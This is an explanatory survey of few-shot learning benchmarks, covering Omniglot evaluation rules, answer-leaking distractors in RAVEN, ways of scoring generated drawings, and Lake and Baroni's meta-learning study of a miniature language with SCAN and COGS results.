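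Developers can get around the shortage of training classes by adding rotated characters, which count as new classes. Slightly shifting or stretching an image leaves the character the same, and Lake and colleagues accept such distortions as a stand-in for the tolerance that human vision already has. They object to rotated characters because the test is meant to show what a learner can do with limited experience, and rotation multiplies the number of classes the learner has practised on. With rotations, the test measures what a learner can do with as much practice as its developers can generate.

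Rotating the characters gives a learner extra training data without any new handwriting, so it might be a reasonable way to make good use of five alphabets. Whether it is fair depends on whether the aim is to build a good classifier or to explain how people learn from so little data.

Rotated characters are nearly as useful as new ones, at least for one network. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, built AttentiveMatcher, a network that compares two images region by region and scores how likely they are to show the same character. On same-alphabet trials, its error rate was 21% after training on a minimal split, and 4.9% when rotations expanded that split to about 584 classes. Training on the full background set of 964 characters gave an error rate of 2.5%, or 1.75% with rotations.

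### Where same-alphabet results stand now

At the time of the 2019 review, all the neural networks that had matched people on same-alphabet trials had trained with rotated characters. In 2020, Feinman and Lake's *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* reported a 5.7% error rate for a neuro-symbolic model that represents characters as pen strokes. AttentiveMatcher then reached 2.5%, better than the human participants, without rotated characters or built-in knowledge of strokes. On the minimal splits, however, it still made about five times as many errors as BPL unless it trained with rotated characters.

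Polis and Ilin also reported a perfect score, but under a different rule. In the original test, each query is a separate question. For the perfect score, the model received all 20 queries for an alphabet together and had to match each to a different choice. Suppose query 1 scores 0.9 with choice A and 0.3 with choice B, while query 2 scores 0.6 with A and 0.5 with B. Taken separately, both queries go to A. If each choice can be used only once, giving A to query 1 and B to query 2 has the higher total (1.4 against 0.9), which corrects the mistake on query 2.

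People in the original experiment did only one trial per alphabet, so they had no such help. The 2019 review also lists an error rate of 1.5% for an earlier network called ARC. This matches the figure that Polis and Ilin give for ARC with joint matching. Its error rate on separate queries was 2.25%.

Recent papers often report Omniglot scores that can't be compared with any of these because, as Polis and Ilin point out, most published work uses the easier test with characters from different alphabets. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) cites 97.6% and 98.7% as the scores to beat on 20-choice trials, from methods published in 2018 and 2022. These scores alone don't show that a model has overtaken people, even though both are higher than the 95.5% that people achieved.

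*Where to Bind Matters* (2026) combines all 50 alphabets and randomly assigns 1,298 characters to training, 162 to testing and the rest to validation. The test characters are new to the network, but it will usually have trained on others from the same alphabet. This is a reasonable test of learning new characters in a familiar script, whereas the original also required the learner to cope with a new script.

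### Options that give the answer away

Distractors can also make a test easier by revealing the right answer. This happened with RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated puzzles modelled on an intelligence test called Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last cell missing, and the solver must work out the grid's rules to choose the missing cell from eight options. The designers made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one, such as its shape, size or colour, so every distractor is a near miss.

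Suppose the right answer is a medium grey triangle. Two distractors change the shape, giving a medium grey square and a medium grey circle. Two others change the size, and the last three change the colour. Six of the eight options are then triangles, six are medium and five are grey. A solver who has never seen the grid can find the right answer by picking the most common value of each attribute.

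In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2021), Hu and colleagues showed that neural networks could learn to pick the right answer from the eight options alone, without the grid. A standard image network reached about 72%, where chance is 12.5%. CoPINet, a network designed to contrast the options with one another, reached about 94%. People had scored about 84% on the complete puzzles, and CoPINet had scored 91% when it was also given the grid.

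Their repaired version, I-RAVEN (Impartial-RAVEN), builds the options in steps. It starts with the right answer and makes a copy with one attribute changed, say a square in place of the triangle. It then copies both options with a second attribute changed, then all four with a third changed. The eight options contain every combination of two shapes, two sizes and two colours, so each value appears four times and no option stands out. Trained on these options alone, the two networks scored about 12% and 14%. With the grid included, CoPINet scored about 46%, roughly half its score on the original puzzles.

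The new options also make partial knowledge easier to interpret. A solver who has worked out only the shape rule can rule out four options and will guess correctly among the rest 25% of the time. A solver who has worked out two rules will be right 50% of the time. An average of 46% could therefore come from solving almost half the puzzles completely or most of them in part. To find out which, the researcher would have to look at the wrong options the model chose.

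### Checks for a designer

The RAVEN result suggests checking a test by training a model on the options without the question and seeing whether it beats chance. The model has to be trained without the question because one trained only on complete puzzles may never have learned to use clues in the options. It also helps to try more than one kind of network. The gap between 72% and 94% shows that one kind can do much worse than another on the same options, so a single model's failure to beat chance doesn't prove that the options contain no clues.

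In Omniglot's original design, the same 20 choices serve for 20 queries and each choice is the right answer once, so a model can't work out the answer to a particular query from the choices alone. But this design also made joint matching possible. A designer who reuses the choices should therefore require models to answer each query separately, as people did.

Distractors also need to resemble the target to a known degree. Bennequin (2022), in *Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks are Too Far From Reality*, found that tasks in tieredImageNet, a popular test with photographs, mostly require models to separate classes with very different meanings. Bennequin used information about the classes to build a more balanced set of tasks, and found that tasks were harder when their classes were more similar. Designers can make a similar measurement with a crude fixed rule. Zou and Kurtz tested a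 simple distance rule, whose accuracy on 20-choice trials fell from 19.3% when the choices came from any alphabet to 8.9% when they all came from one. Reporting such a baseline for each set of distractors would help readers judge whether two scores come from equally hard tests.

A distractor can be so similar to the correct answer that it is arguably correct too, and a learner may then lose marks for a sensible choice. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), which tests whether models that process images and text can tell if two pictures show the same character, never pairs "a" with "A" as an example of different characters. Mixing alphabets creates the same risk, since the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A look alike. If two of them were among the choices, a person could not tell from the drawing alone which was correct.

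The surest way to find such trials is to test people on them and report accuracy separately for each type of distractor. If people and a model both do worse with same-alphabet distractors, those trials may be harder or less clear. If only the model does worse, it was probably relying on a coarse cue, such as the script. This requires more participants than the original Omniglot experiment had. With 400 answers and an error rate of 4.5%, the standard error is about one percentage point. Splitting those answers equally among four types of distractor would double the standard error for each type.

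## Scoring reproductions and newly invented examples

Producing a signal is harder for a learner than recognising it, as the whistle reproductions suggested. Production tests also avoid the problems with distractors, but they are more difficult to score.

The difference between the two abilities can be stated mathematically. Let o be an image and z its category. A discriminative model represents p(z | o), the probability of each category given the image. A generative model represents p(o, z), the probability of each image and category occurring together. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) explain in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* that p(o, z) contains more information. Dividing it by the total probability of the image gives p(z | o), but p(o, z) can't be recovered from p(z | o) alone, which doesn't show how common or natural an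 image is. A model could be 99% sure that an image is a "b" rather than a "d" whether the image is a neat letter or a blob with a bump on the right. Peters and colleagues add that a network trained only to classify may still learn some of the extra information, so its training goal alone doesn't determine what it could produce.

Many production tasks are harder to score because they have no single right answer. A researcher can score a reproduced whistle by measuring how far it is from the original, but thousands of different drawings would be acceptable as a new example of a character, and an exact copy of the study example arguably shouldn't count.

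### Four kinds of score

One option is to compute the likelihood a model assigns to people's drawings instead of scoring its own. This works only for models that assign probabilities to images, and it can mislead when the test categories are new. In *Diversity vs. Recognizability*, Boutin, Singhal and colleagues (2022) point out that models sometimes assign higher likelihoods to images unlike their training data than to similar ones. They also reject two standard scores for image generators, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance. Both are biased even with 50,000 images, and Omniglot has only 20 drawings per character. Both also rely on a classifier whose features may mean little for categories it never saw.

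Another option is to give the model's drawings to a separate classifier and count how often it assigns them to the intended category. This measures how recognisable the drawings are, but a model that only copied its examples would get a nearly perfect score.

Measures of variety give a low score to a model that only copies the study example. The usual method converts each drawing into a list of numbers, using a network trained to give similar lists to similar images, and measures the distances between lists. Diversity is the spread of a model's drawings around their own average, while originality is the distance of a single drawing from the study example. A model that drew the same distorted version every time would have no diversity but might score high on originality. A model that scribbled at random could get the highest score on either measure, so a variety score means little without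 a fidelity score.

Finally, people can judge the output. In a visual Turing test, judges try to tell a machine's drawings from people's. The score is the percentage they identify correctly, and the best result for the machine is 50%, which is what judges would get by guessing.

### Visual Turing tests on Omniglot

In 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum tested BPL, their model that represents a character as a program for drawing it. In one test, people and BPL each saw a single image of an unfamiliar character and produced new examples of it. Judges who tried to identify the machine's examples were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance. If "reliably" refers to the usual 5% threshold, two or three judges would be expected to reach it by luck.

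In another test, the judges tried to tell the sequences of pen strokes that people had used from the sequences that BPL had inferred, and were right 59% of the time. In a third, people and BPL saw a few characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and invented new ones to go with them. The judges were right 49% of the time.

If a judge spotted the machine with certainty in some trials and guessed in the rest, an average of 52% correct would mean certainty in 4% of trials, and 59% would mean certainty in 18%. The stroke test was the hardest for BPL to pass. It is also the most direct test of whether a model divides a character into the same parts as people do, because two finished drawings can look equally human even if only one is made of sensible strokes.

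By 2019, neural networks could also produce new examples of a character from a single image. Lake and colleagues reviewed their output in that year's progress report and found some of it convincing. Two of the networks varied some characters too much, and another varied them too little. Many strokes ran together where a person would make distinct pen movements. When networks invented new characters, the results were often blurry. The reviewers attributed these problems to training only on finished images.

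The reviewers doubted that these networks would pass a visual Turing test, but nobody had tested this. They based this judgement on looking at examples, and they had designed the rival model.

### Fidelity plotted against variety

Newly invented examples can vary too much or too little, so Boutin and colleagues plotted each model by the diversity and recognisability of its examples. On Omniglot, generative adversarial networks, which are trained to generate images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, produced recognisable characters that were nearly alike. Variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images and rebuild them, produced more varied characters that were harder to recognise.

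A single training choice could move a model a long way across the plot. One autoencoder learned from small sets of drawings of the same character. As the researchers increased the set size from 2 drawings to 20, recognisability rose from 53% to 96% but diversity fell by half. Reporting only recognisability would have hidden the loss of diversity.

The version trained on 20 drawings came almost level with people on the plot. But the people who drew the Omniglot characters were told to copy them, as Boutin and colleagues acknowledge, so their drawings vary less than if they had tried to be inventive. A model that matches the human point therefore varies a character about as much as people do when carefully copying it.

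The same group therefore moved to drawings of objects. In *Diffusion Models as Artists*, Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023) used drawings from Quick, Draw!, an online challenge whose players had less than 20 seconds to draw a named object. The researchers sorted the drawings into 665 visual concepts, separating digital clocks from clocks with hands, for example. They trained models on 550 concepts, then had them produce variations of one drawing from each of the other 115. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image in many small steps, were the most successful.

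The researchers grouped each model's drawings by originality and measured recognisability within each group. At an originality of 0.75, people's drawings were recognisable 96% of the time. The best diffusion model reached 92% and a simpler one 87%, so the best model failed about twice as often as people. A third diffusion model scored close to 100%, but only at an originality of about 0.25, where its drawings were very similar to the study example.

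Unlike the simpler model, the best model had guidance, a setting that strengthens the influence of the study example. Without guidance, the originality of the model's drawings ranged from 0.40 to 1.15 and their recognisability from 97% down to 70%. With strong guidance, recognisability never fell below 97%, but originality never rose above 0.75. No setting matched people on highly original drawings.

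Boutin and colleagues looked for an explanation by asking 102 people to mark the parts of a drawing that mattered for recognising it. People marked a few small regions, such as the ears of a cat's head, while the best model gave weight to the whole outline. The researchers speculate that people keep a few decisive features fixed and let everything else vary.

A year later, in *Latent Representation Matters*, Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024) described the gap between humans and machines as "almost closed". They used diffusion models that worked on a compressed code of the image, and compared six extra training objectives that shape this code. The best objective pulls drawings of a concept towards a typical example, or prototype. On a plot of average originality against average recognisability, the model trained with it was 0.04 from the human point, compared with 0.15 for a model whose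 extra objective was to classify the training categories.

The best-performing objective comes from prototypical networks, and the classifier that scored recognisability was also a prototypical network, so the model may have gained partly by learning the scorer's measure of similarity. Boutin and colleagues warn that their scoring networks may not match human perception, but argue that the comparison is fair because the same networks score people and machines. That argument covers errors that affect everyone equally, but the scorer could still favour models trained the way it was. A comparison of which regions mattered to people and to the models gives independent support for the result, since the prototype model was closest to people there too.

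The plot also compares averages, so a model could match the human average while still failing on the most original drawings. In the 2023 study, the models fell behind mainly on these drawings.

Both studies have the same problem with their human baseline. The players saw a word such as "cat" and drew something they had known since childhood, whereas the models saw one drawing from a category absent from their training. The human curve therefore measures how well people draw familiar things, not how well they learn a category from one example. People who had to vary an unfamiliar shape might do worse, which would narrow the gap.

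### A related test of current models

In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) tested 14 current multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. Each model received a canvas with a starting shape and had to turn it into the most original drawing it could. It drew by calling simple tools for lines, circles and so on, and saw the canvas after each turn. The task tests invention rather than learning a new category from an example, but it raises the same scoring questions. People rated 2,100 of the models' drawings and 300 human drawings, with 12 ratings for each drawing.

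On a scale from 0 to 1, the 14 models averaged 0.56 for creativity and 0.45 for recognisability, while people averaged 0.41 and 0.53. The models varied widely. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.81 for creativity and 0.73 for recognisability, and three other models also scored above the human average on both measures.

The other models' drawings were less recognisable partly because of the task they were given. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Luna that a viewer should be able to identify the subject, its recognisability rose from 0.35 to 0.52, nearly the human average. The comparison with people is also slightly uneven, because the human drawings started from similar but not identical shapes.

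These ratings miss repetition, which shows only when a model's drawings are viewed together. Each model made 150 drawings, five for each of 30 starting shapes, and made each one with no memory of the rest. GPT-6 Astra drew a snail in 36 of them, half of Mistral Large 3's drawings contained a robot, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave 92 of its drawings titles containing the word "cosmic". A rater who sees one snail may well find it creative. A measure of variety across the set would have shown the repetition, although a person might also return to favourite subjects over 150 drawings.

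### From passing as human to having learned the parts

A program that traced the study example and added a slight wobble to each line would have no representation of strokes, so it could not use a stroke from one character to build another. Yet a judge would struggle to tell one of its drawings from a person's careful copy, and a classifier would recognise nearly all its drawings. The designer could even adjust the wobble until the drawings were as diverse as those by the people who copied the Omniglot characters.

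Scoring both fidelity and variety rules out exact copying and random scribbling, but a program can still score well on both without rearranging a character's parts. To test whether a learner has found the parts, researchers need outputs that arrange those parts differently. BPL's success at inventing characters for an alphabet is better evidence that it has found the parts than its success at producing new examples of one character. Even so, the judges only had to decide whether a person or BPL had drawn the new characters, not whether the characters reused the alphabet's strokes.

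### Inventing alien figures

Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2024) made arrangement easier to check in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* by using "alien figures", each made of one to three geometric shapes joined along sides of equal length. A figure counts as new only if it has different shapes, a different join or a different rotation, so wobbly lines alone cannot make it new. In each trial, participants saw the four available shapes and one to six study examples that shared a name. Some concepts required a particular shape, and others required any shape joined to a copy of itself.

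In the classification task, participants decided whether each of 9 to 13 further figures had the same name as the study examples, and the researchers analysed 77 people's answers. People readily accepted rotated copies of these examples, even when all the examples had the same orientation. They also accepted the same shapes joined in a new way.

The main model represents each concept as a short program that generates all the figures belonging to it. It gives more weight to simple programs and, among the programs that fit the examples, to those that generate fewer figures. Suppose three study examples fit two programs, one that generates 4 figures and another that generates 40. The probability of drawing those examples at random is (1/4)³ under the first program and (1/40)³ under the second, so the examples support the narrower concept 1,000 times more strongly, before simplicity is taken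 into account.

After the researchers fitted the model's settings to the human answers, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.901 with people's choices. The correlation fell to 0.810 when the model could not require a particular shape, and to 0.835 when it could not express rules such as "any shape twice". A rule that compared images using a network trained on other pictures reached 0.577, while the same kind of rule reached 0.813 when it compared written descriptions of each figure's shapes, joins and rotation. Most of the model's advantage over the image-based rule therefore came from having the parts described explicitly, and a smaller share came from the programs. The network had no training on alien figures, so its low score is weak evidence of what a trained network could do.

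The generation task separated the models much more sharply than classification did. Participants built one new figure for each concept by dragging and joining shapes on a screen. Zhou and colleagues scored each model by the average log-likelihood it gave to the participants' figures. The program model scored −5.18, or a typical probability of about 1 in 180 for each figure. The rule based on written descriptions, which had come fairly close to the program model in classification, scored −10.35, or about 1 in 31,000.

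The program model did worse, at −5.40, when it kept the settings fitted to the classification answers. People evidently treated the two tasks differently, most clearly in a habit the researchers call completing the pattern. If three study examples showed a figure in three of its four possible rotations, participants tended to build the fourth. If each example used a different one of the four shapes, they tended to use the remaining one. People completed such patterns 59% of the time. But in the classification task, they were less willing to accept figures with an unseen shape, even when the rule allowed them.

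The program model could not reproduce this habit because it treats each example as an independent draw from the concept. After three rotations, it assigns the fourth no higher a probability than the others. In another 14% of these trials, people rearranged parts of the study examples into a more complex figure, which the model often failed to predict.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that people asked to produce an example may think about what would make a good one, or about what the experimenter wants. Participants also seemed to favour certain rotations because those rotations took fewer clicks, so a model that predicted these choices would reflect the effects of the screen controls as well as human thinking.

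The human baseline also excludes 42 of the 130 people who passed the initial quiz, because they only ever copied a study example. About 64% of figures were new whether or not people were told to avoid copies. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people generalise, but a model that only copied would have behaved like almost a third of the participants. This is another reason not to treat human-likeness as proof of generalisation.

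To capture the remaining habits, the researchers built a neuro-symbolic model. One neural network chooses the next shape, another chooses where to attach it, and an ordinary drawing program adds it to the figure. There were too few human answers to train these networks, so the researchers also used many episodes generated by the program model, along with artificial episodes that showed how to complete patterns and rearrange parts. On human figures held back from training, the neuro-symbolic model scored −4.44 and the program model −4.74, which means the neuro-symbolic model made each figure about a third more probable on average.

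About two thirds of this gain remained when the researchers left out the artificial episodes, so it did not depend entirely on practising the two habits. They also withheld every human trial with an incomplete pattern, and the full model still completed patterns at rates often closer to people's. But it had practised that habit on the artificial episodes, so the result doesn't explain why people have it. The model also had a built-in list of nine shapes, and the participants had their four on the screen, so neither had to discover the parts, unlike listeners who hear an unfamiliar set of whistles.

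## Learning a miniature language from fourteen examples

The people who built alien figures could see every available shape on the screen, but participants in Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment had to work out what each word of a language did before they could combine the words. Four of the language's seven words name colours, and the other three are function words, which act on the colours around them.

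### The study examples

Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They all learned from the same 14 pairs of instructions and outputs, except that words were matched with colours at random. The table shows one such matching.

| Stage | Study examples |
|---|---|
| Colour words | dax → RED; wif → GREEN; lug → BLUE; zup → YELLOW |
| "fep" | dax fep → RED RED RED; lug fep → BLUE BLUE BLUE |
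| "blicket" | wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN; lug blicket wif → BLUE GREEN BLUE |
| "kiki" | lug kiki wif → GREEN BLUE; dax kiki lug → BLUE RED |
| Combinations | lug fep kiki wif → GREEN BLUE BLUE BLUE; lug kiki wif fep → GREEN GREEN GREEN BLUE; wif kiki dax blicket lug → RED BLUE RED GREEN; wif blicket dax kiki lug → BLUE GREEN RED GREEN |

Participants learned the three function words in separate stages, in random order, and saw all 14 pairs together in a final stage. Before each test, they filled in the covered output of one study example at a time and received feedback, until they got every example right or had gone through the set three times. The study examples stayed on the screen during the tests, so wrong answers were probably not due to forgetting a word.

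All ten queries were new, and each contained "zup", which appeared in the study examples only on its own. One query, "zup fep", differed from a study example by a single word, while the others required at least two changes. Some combined the function words in ways that no study example did.

### From words to circles

The correct answers come from a set of rewrite rules that Lake and Baroni call an interpretation grammar. Besides the tripling rule for "fep", it has these rules for function words:

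⟦u₁ blicket u₂⟧ → ⟦u₁⟧⟦u₂⟧⟦u₁⟧

⟦x₁ kiki x₂⟧ → ⟦x₂⟧⟦x₁⟧

Unlike u, which stands for a single colour word, x can be any string of words, including one that contains other function words. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "kiki" therefore takes everything to its left and everything to its right, and swaps them. The rule for "blicket" then applies to the part that is left over:

⟦wif blicket dax kiki lug⟧ → ⟦lug⟧⟦wif blicket dax⟧

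→ ⟦lug⟧⟦wif⟧⟦dax⟧⟦wif⟧

→ BLUE GREEN RED GREEN

A learner could also work out "dax kiki lug" first and then put a green circle on each side, which gives GREEN BLUE RED GREEN. The separate examples of "blicket" and "kiki" don't rule this out, so participants saw the full instruction with its correct answer as one of the 14 study examples.

The hardest query was "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep". The word "kiki" swaps the outputs of its two sides, so the output for "dax fep" (RED RED RED) comes before the output for "zup blicket wif" (YELLOW GREEN YELLOW). The full answer is RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. The instruction has three function words and six output circles, but no study example has more than two function words or four circles.

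### How people did

Lake and Baroni analysed 25 of the 30 participants, excluding those who had failed two or more attention checks, in which the answer was visible on the screen. They also dropped the answers from any stage in which a participant did not reproduce every study example, which removed another 13% of the data. Of the remaining answers, 80.7% matched the grammar exactly.

Without these exclusions, accuracy on the same data was 72.0%, as first reported in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019). The higher figure, with exclusions, is better for comparison with a network that receives every study example without error, but 72.0% is closer to what a researcher would get from ordinary online participants.

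People were right 88.0% of the time on the "fep" query, 83.3% on the "blicket" queries and 86.4% on the "kiki" queries. In the final stage, which combined the function words, they were right 76.0% of the time. On outputs longer than any they had studied, the figure was 72.5%.

This last figure comes from two queries, each with six circles in its answer. Twenty people answered both, and 29 of the 40 answers were right. One query was "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", whose answer is six yellow circles. Someone who forgot to swap the two sides of "kiki" would still get it right, so it is a weak test of that rule. On the other query, worked through above, 14 of the 20 were right. The result still shows that most of these participants could apply the rules to longer instructions, but it is based on few answers.

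Two patterns accounted for fewer than half of all errors. In one-to-one errors, which made up 24.4% of all errors, people gave exactly one circle for each word, as if the function words were also names of colours. For "zup kiki dax", this would mean YELLOW, then an arbitrary colour for "kiki", then RED. In the second pattern, which Lake and Baroni call iconic concatenation, people kept the outputs in the same order as the words. This accounted for 23.3% of the errors on instructions containing "kiki". Of the 22 people who answered "zup kiki dax", 19 correctly gave RED YELLOW, two kept the word order and gave YELLOW RED, and one made a one-to-one error.

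### Guesses without any examples

These errors suggest that people start with assumptions about how a language works. To examine these assumptions directly, Lake and Baroni gave new participants seven instructions without any study examples and asked for plausible guesses. The instructions, such as "fep", "fep fep", "fep wif" and "fep dax fep", used five unknown words. Participants answered all seven on one page and could revise their answers to keep them consistent.

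The researchers analysed the answers of 29 people and found two biases: 18 people gave one circle per word, and 23 kept the circles in the order of the words. A third bias, mutual exclusivity, is the assumption that different words have different meanings, and 27 people followed it by giving a different answer to each instruction. Seventeen (58.6%) gave answers consistent with all three biases. Someone with these biases who chose red for "fep" and blue for "dax" would answer "fep dax fep" with RED BLUE RED.

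The biases lead to mistakes on function words, but they also make learning possible. Lake and colleagues point out that people who treated each instruction as a whole that could not be broken into parts would have no basis for answering a new one. Someone who assumes that each word makes its own constant contribution can rule out most of the hypotheses that fit a few examples.

### Practising on many languages

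Meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) is Lake and Baroni's method for giving a neural network useful assumptions through practice. In *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, Lake (2019) trained networks with an added memory on a series of small language problems. MLC builds on this work but uses a standard transformer.

The researchers generated 100,000 training episodes, each with its own grammar. Four words received random colours, and three became function words. For each function word, a program chose whether it takes one argument or two, and whether an argument can be a longer string or only a single colour word. It then made up an output pattern with up to eight slots, each filled by one of the arguments. One such rule is

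⟦u₁ lug x₁⟧ → ⟦x₁⟧⟦u₁⟧⟦x₁⟧⟦u₁⟧⟦u₁⟧.

Every grammar also had a default rule for joining outputs from left to right. The program produced up to 14 study examples and 10 queries from each grammar, none longer than eight words or eight circles.

In one training episode, "kiki" means BLUE and "tufa" means PURPLE, while "fep" swaps the colours on either side of it. The word "zup" repeats whatever comes before it three times, so "kiki tufa zup" gives BLUE PURPLE BLUE PURPLE BLUE PURPLE.

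The network has about 1.4 million weights, which do not change at test time. It reads the query and the study examples together, with special symbols marking where each begins and ends, and produces the answer one circle at a time.

Training also used each study example as an extra query, which the network could answer by finding the example in its input and copying the output. When Willkomm and colleagues retrained the network without these extra queries, its accuracy on new queries fell from 95% to 69%. Looking things up in the study examples therefore seems to be an important part of what the network learns in training.

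Lake and Baroni kept the grammar of the human experiment out of training, including versions with other words or colours, but they did not exclude its individual rules. A training episode could contain a tripling rule or a swapping rule, as the "kiki tufa" episode does, as long as the grammar's three rules did not all appear together. In the test, the network therefore had to handle a new combination of the kinds of rules it had practised many times.

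### Errors in the training targets

Lake and Baroni wanted to model people's mistakes as well as their correct answers, so they did not always train MLC on the right answers. For 80% of the training queries, the target was the answer that follows from the grammar. They chose this share to approximate the human accuracy of 80.7%. For the other 20%, a program generated the target using one of two methods, with equal probability. One method translated each word into a single colour, using an arbitrary colour for any function word. The other applied the grammar but had a 50% chance of reversing the arguments of each two-argument function word.

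This procedure largely determines how often the trained network will be right. For a query with one two-argument function word, such as "zup kiki dax", the training target would be right 80% of the time by design. It would be right another 5% of the time by luck, because the program chose the noisy grammar but did not reverse the arguments. A network that had learned the targets perfectly would therefore be right 85% of the time. On three queries of this sort shown by Lake and Baroni, the trained network was right on 85.4%, 85.9% and 86% of attempts.

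The recipe may also explain why one-to-one translations made up 56.3% of the network's errors, more than twice the human share. For a query with one two-argument word, the recipe produces a one-to-one target 10% of the time and a reversed one 5% of the time, so two thirds of the wrong targets are one-to-one translations.

The overall rate and the main types of human-like error were thus built into the training data, so reproducing them is weak evidence that networks naturally err as people do. The network still had to transfer these errors to a new language, which it could not do by memorising particular answers. The evidence for systematic generalisation depends less on these built-in errors, because Lake and Baroni also trained a variant whose targets always followed the grammar, and it scored 93.6% on the human test, averaged over ten training runs.

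### How the model compared with people

An answer can be obtained from the trained network by choosing the most probable circle at each step, or by drawing an answer at random in proportion to the network's probabilities, which imitates asking many different people. In Lake and Baroni's best run, the first method gave the right answer to all ten queries. With the second method, 82.4% of the same network's answers were right, close to the 80.7% that people achieved.

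The 100% is not directly comparable with the human figure. For the four queries whose answers Lake and Baroni display in full, the most common human answer was always correct, so scoring people by their most common answer would also give 100% on those queries. The 100% also comes from an unusually good run. Ten runs that differed in their random starting weights and other chance factors averaged 92.9%, and the researchers picked the most systematic run by how probable it made the correct answers on this same test. They note that performance on separate validation grammars could also have identified the good runs.

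On the two queries with six-circle answers, the network's sampled accuracy was 77.8%, against 72.5% for people. It was right 69.5% of the time on "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", close to the human rate of 70%, so its advantage came from the other query, where the answer is six yellow circles even if the arguments are reversed. Both answers were longer than those in the study examples, but the network's training episodes had included answers of up to eight circles.

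Lake and Baroni compared the models more formally by the log-likelihood each gave to all the human answers, allowing each model a lapse rate. The model in the bottom row of the table chooses every symbol at random, so it gives each symbol a probability of 1 in 7. Its total log-likelihood implies that the human answers contain about 990 symbols. The middle column uses this number to convert each model's total to a typical probability per symbol.

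| Model | Log-likelihood, language task | Typical probability per symbol | Log-likelihood, guessing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLC, trained for both tasks | −349.2 | 0.70 | −635.7 |
| True grammar plus human biases | −357.2 | 0.70 | −1,008.5 |
| MLC | −358.1 | 0.70 | −693.1 |
| MLC, correct targets only | −496.9 | 0.61 | −1,218.3 |
| True grammar plus random lapses | −538.8 | 0.58 | – |
| Transformer without meta-learning | −1,264.7 | 0.28 | – |
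| MLC, trained only to copy | −1,586.4 | 0.20 | −1,341.4 |
| Random choice | −1,926.5 | 0.14 | −1,547.0 |

The transformer without meta-learning got every query wrong in all ten runs, even though Lake and Baroni used its weights from the point in training where it scored best on the test. The recurrent networks in the 2019 study never exceeded 2.5% accuracy.

The symbolic model with human biases received the true grammar and passed its answers through the same error-making procedure that produced MLC's training targets. It tied with ordinary MLC on the language task, so the human answers there give no reason to prefer a network over explicit rules. MLC's problem was harder, though, because it had to infer the grammar from the study examples. Training the network on both tasks gave it a lead of 8.0 points over the symbolic model, which just meets the threshold of 8 that the researchers had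 set. The jointly trained network's advantage over ordinary MLC on the language task was uncertain across repeated training runs (p = 0.062). Lake, Jagadish and Jiang returned to these human answers in 2026 with a hybrid of Bayesian and neural methods.

MLC's lead was much larger on the guessing task. For this task the researchers trained the network directly on the answers of 23 or 24 participants and had it predict the rest. It answered the seven instructions one at a time, treating its earlier answers as study examples, so that the probability of a whole set of answers was

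P(y₁, …, y₇ | x₁, …, x₇) = P(y₁ | x₁) × P(y₂ | x₂, x₁, y₁) × … × P(y₇ | x₇, x₁, y₁, …, x₆, y₆),

where x is an instruction and y the answer to it. In 65.0% of samples, the network gave the same pattern of answers as the most common human response. The symbolic model for this task applied the three biases to every answer, apart from random lapses, and could not learn other habits from the data. About two fifths of the participants departed from at least one bias, so some of MLC's advantage comes from having learned from human answers that the symbolic model could not use.

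In a further experiment, the network trained on both tasks was more rigid than people. Lake and Baroni gave 22 people short problems in which some study examples contradicted mutual exclusivity, or in which more colours were available. People relaxed the bias in these cases and followed it in 68.2% of answers overall, while the network followed it in 98.0%. After they trained a network on these same human answers, its rate was 68.6%. They acknowledge that a model reproducing its training data is weak evidence. The contrast between the two networks shows that human-like flexibility did not emerge from practice on the other tasks.

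### SCAN and COGS

The miniature language was designed to compare models with people. To see whether MLC also helps on larger problems, Lake and Baroni used two established benchmarks. One was SCAN, which *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced to test recurrent networks. It has 20,910 commands, each paired with a sequence of actions, so "jump twice" is paired with JUMP JUMP.

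Test accuracy depends heavily on how researchers divide these commands between training and testing. With a random split, the best recurrent network got 99.8% of the test commands right. In the "add jump" split, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, but full sets of commands for "walk", "run" and "look". The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. In the length split, the training commands require at most 22 actions and the test commands require between 24 and 48. The best network got 20.8% of these right.

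The other benchmark was COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020), in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. It includes 21 kinds of difference between training and test sentences. Most concern individual words. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as the subject of a sentence, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog," where it is the object. Three concern sentence structure, such as phrases nested more deeply than in training. Standard networks scored 96–99% on test sentences without these differences but only 16–35% on sentences with them.

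MLC must be trained on many different languages, but each benchmark has only one. Lake and Baroni therefore made new episodes by shuffling the meanings of words. In one SCAN episode "walk" might mean LOOK and in another JUMP, and the network had to infer the meaning from ten study examples. The meanings of words like "twice" stayed fixed. At test time every word had its original meaning, and in the "add jump" split the study examples always included "jump" with the answer JUMP.

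MLC had an error rate of 0.22% on this split, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer without meta-learning. Its error rates were also below 0.1% on two SCAN splits that test new combinations of known words. On the 18 word-level gaps in COGS, its error rate was 0.87%, compared with 6.08% for the ordinary transformer.

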